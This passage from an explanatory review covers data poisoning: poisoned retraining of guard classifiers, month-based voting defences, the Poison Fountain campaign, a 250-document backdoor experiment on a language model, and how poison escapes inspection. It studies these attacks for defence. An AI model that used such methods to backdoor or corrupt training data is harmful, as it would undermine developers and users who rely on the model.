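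Small training sets that owners update quickly can be easier to poison. Guard classifiers screen requests to a language model. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that about 1% poison nearly disabled one when its owner rapidly retrained it on new attacks.

### Limiting poison by time

Where anyone can post data, an owner may have no good reason to assume a limit on the number of poisoned examples. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, proposed limiting the attack by time instead. Their attacker may add or remove any number of examples but can't backdate them. They describe an attack by its earliness (how long before the end of data collection it began) and its duration (how long it lasted).

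Their defence trains one model on each month's data and lets the most recent models vote. Suppose 24 monthly models vote and an attack began six months ago. The attacker may control the latest six models, but the other 18 are clean. If those 18 vote 13 to 5 for the right answer, it still wins 13 to 11 at worst. As in Levine and Feizi's voting method, the guarantee holds whatever the affected models do, but here a single month could contain a million poisoned examples without changing the result.

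One attack can affect more models if each model trains on several months of data. A three-month attack affects three models when each trains on one month of data, but 14 when each trains on 12 months.

Wang and Feizi tested the method on 191,939 headlines published by HuffPost between 2012 and 2017, which the models had to sort into 41 categories. A single model trained on the latest month was right 54.09% of the time. Using 24 monthly models reduced accuracy only slightly, and for a sizeable share of the test headlines, the vote was guaranteed to withstand attacks that had begun up to 8 to 11 months earlier. It also withstood attacks lasting up to 6 to 9 months, whenever they occurred. News topics change quickly, so older data were of limited use. For some categories, such as travel, a model trained on 12 months did better than one trained on a single month, and splitting the data would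 reduce accuracy more in tasks of that kind.

The method depends on reliable dates. In split-view poisoning, an attacker replaces a picture after the maintainer has listed it, so the listed date would be older than the attack. Using the download date avoids this, but then all the data in a dataset downloaded in one month would have the same date, and the vote would offer no protection. The guarantee also no longer holds if an attacker keeps posting poison for years.

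### Public campaigns

Some people openly try to spoil AI training data. Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, asks website owners to direct AI companies' crawlers to deliberately faulty text, such as computer code with hidden errors. Its anonymous organisers say they want to damage AI systems, but this does not show that any model has become worse.

Even a record of crawler visits would show only that a company had collected the text. The company might discard it before training, and the model might learn little from what remained. To measure an effect, researchers would have to train matching models with and without the text and compare them on clean tests, as Halder and colleagues did with their own poison.

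The 250-document experiment is weak evidence that such a campaign would work. Those documents all taught the same response to the same rare phrase, whereas scattered errors compete with correct text on the same subjects. Lu and colleagues' networks lost almost no accuracy when 3% of their training images had wrong labels. Their task was much simpler, but the result suggests that unoptimised errors must make up a large share of the data to do noticeable harm. A campaign might have more success on an obscure subject where it could supply most of the available text, though that would be closer to a targeted attack.

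### The dispute over practical risk

Anthropic itself gives reasons why the number of documents may matter less than it seems. An attacker's main difficulty is getting any particular page into the training data, and someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could simply make it longer. The backdoor then has to survive later training and any defences the developer adds. The developer can also inspect both the data and the finished model after the attacker has committed to the poison.

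Carlini and colleagues checked whether anyone had already used expired domains to poison CC-3M or LAION-400M. They searched for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. In CC-3M, the only clear match belonged to a company that resold domain names and replaced every picture with an advertisement. They found no malicious case in LAION-400M, though they checked only a sample of the domains with changed pictures. As of 2023, they knew of no real attack on any web-scale dataset. Backdoors could still have gone unnoticed, however, because a successful one leaves ordinary performance intact.

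A developer can inspect training data after an attacker has poisoned it, but this helps only if the inspection can find the poison. If every document in the 13-billion-parameter model's training data were as long as the poisoned ones, there would be about 155 million of them. A reviewer who read 10,000 chosen at random would have less than a 2% chance of seeing any of the 250 poisoned documents. An automatic search for gibberish could do far better against that attack, but it wouldn't find poison that looked like ordinary text. Souly and colleagues add that attackers have more places to insert poison in larger datasets, but need about the same number of poisoned documents.

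Neither side's evidence shows that an outsider could raise a large model's error on everyone's inputs. Poisoning 3% of a dataset the size of LAION-400M would take about 12 million images, roughly 60 times as many as $1,000 would have bought. Indiscriminate poisoning is a more immediate risk for small datasets that take in data from the public, such as the mail used to train a spam filter.
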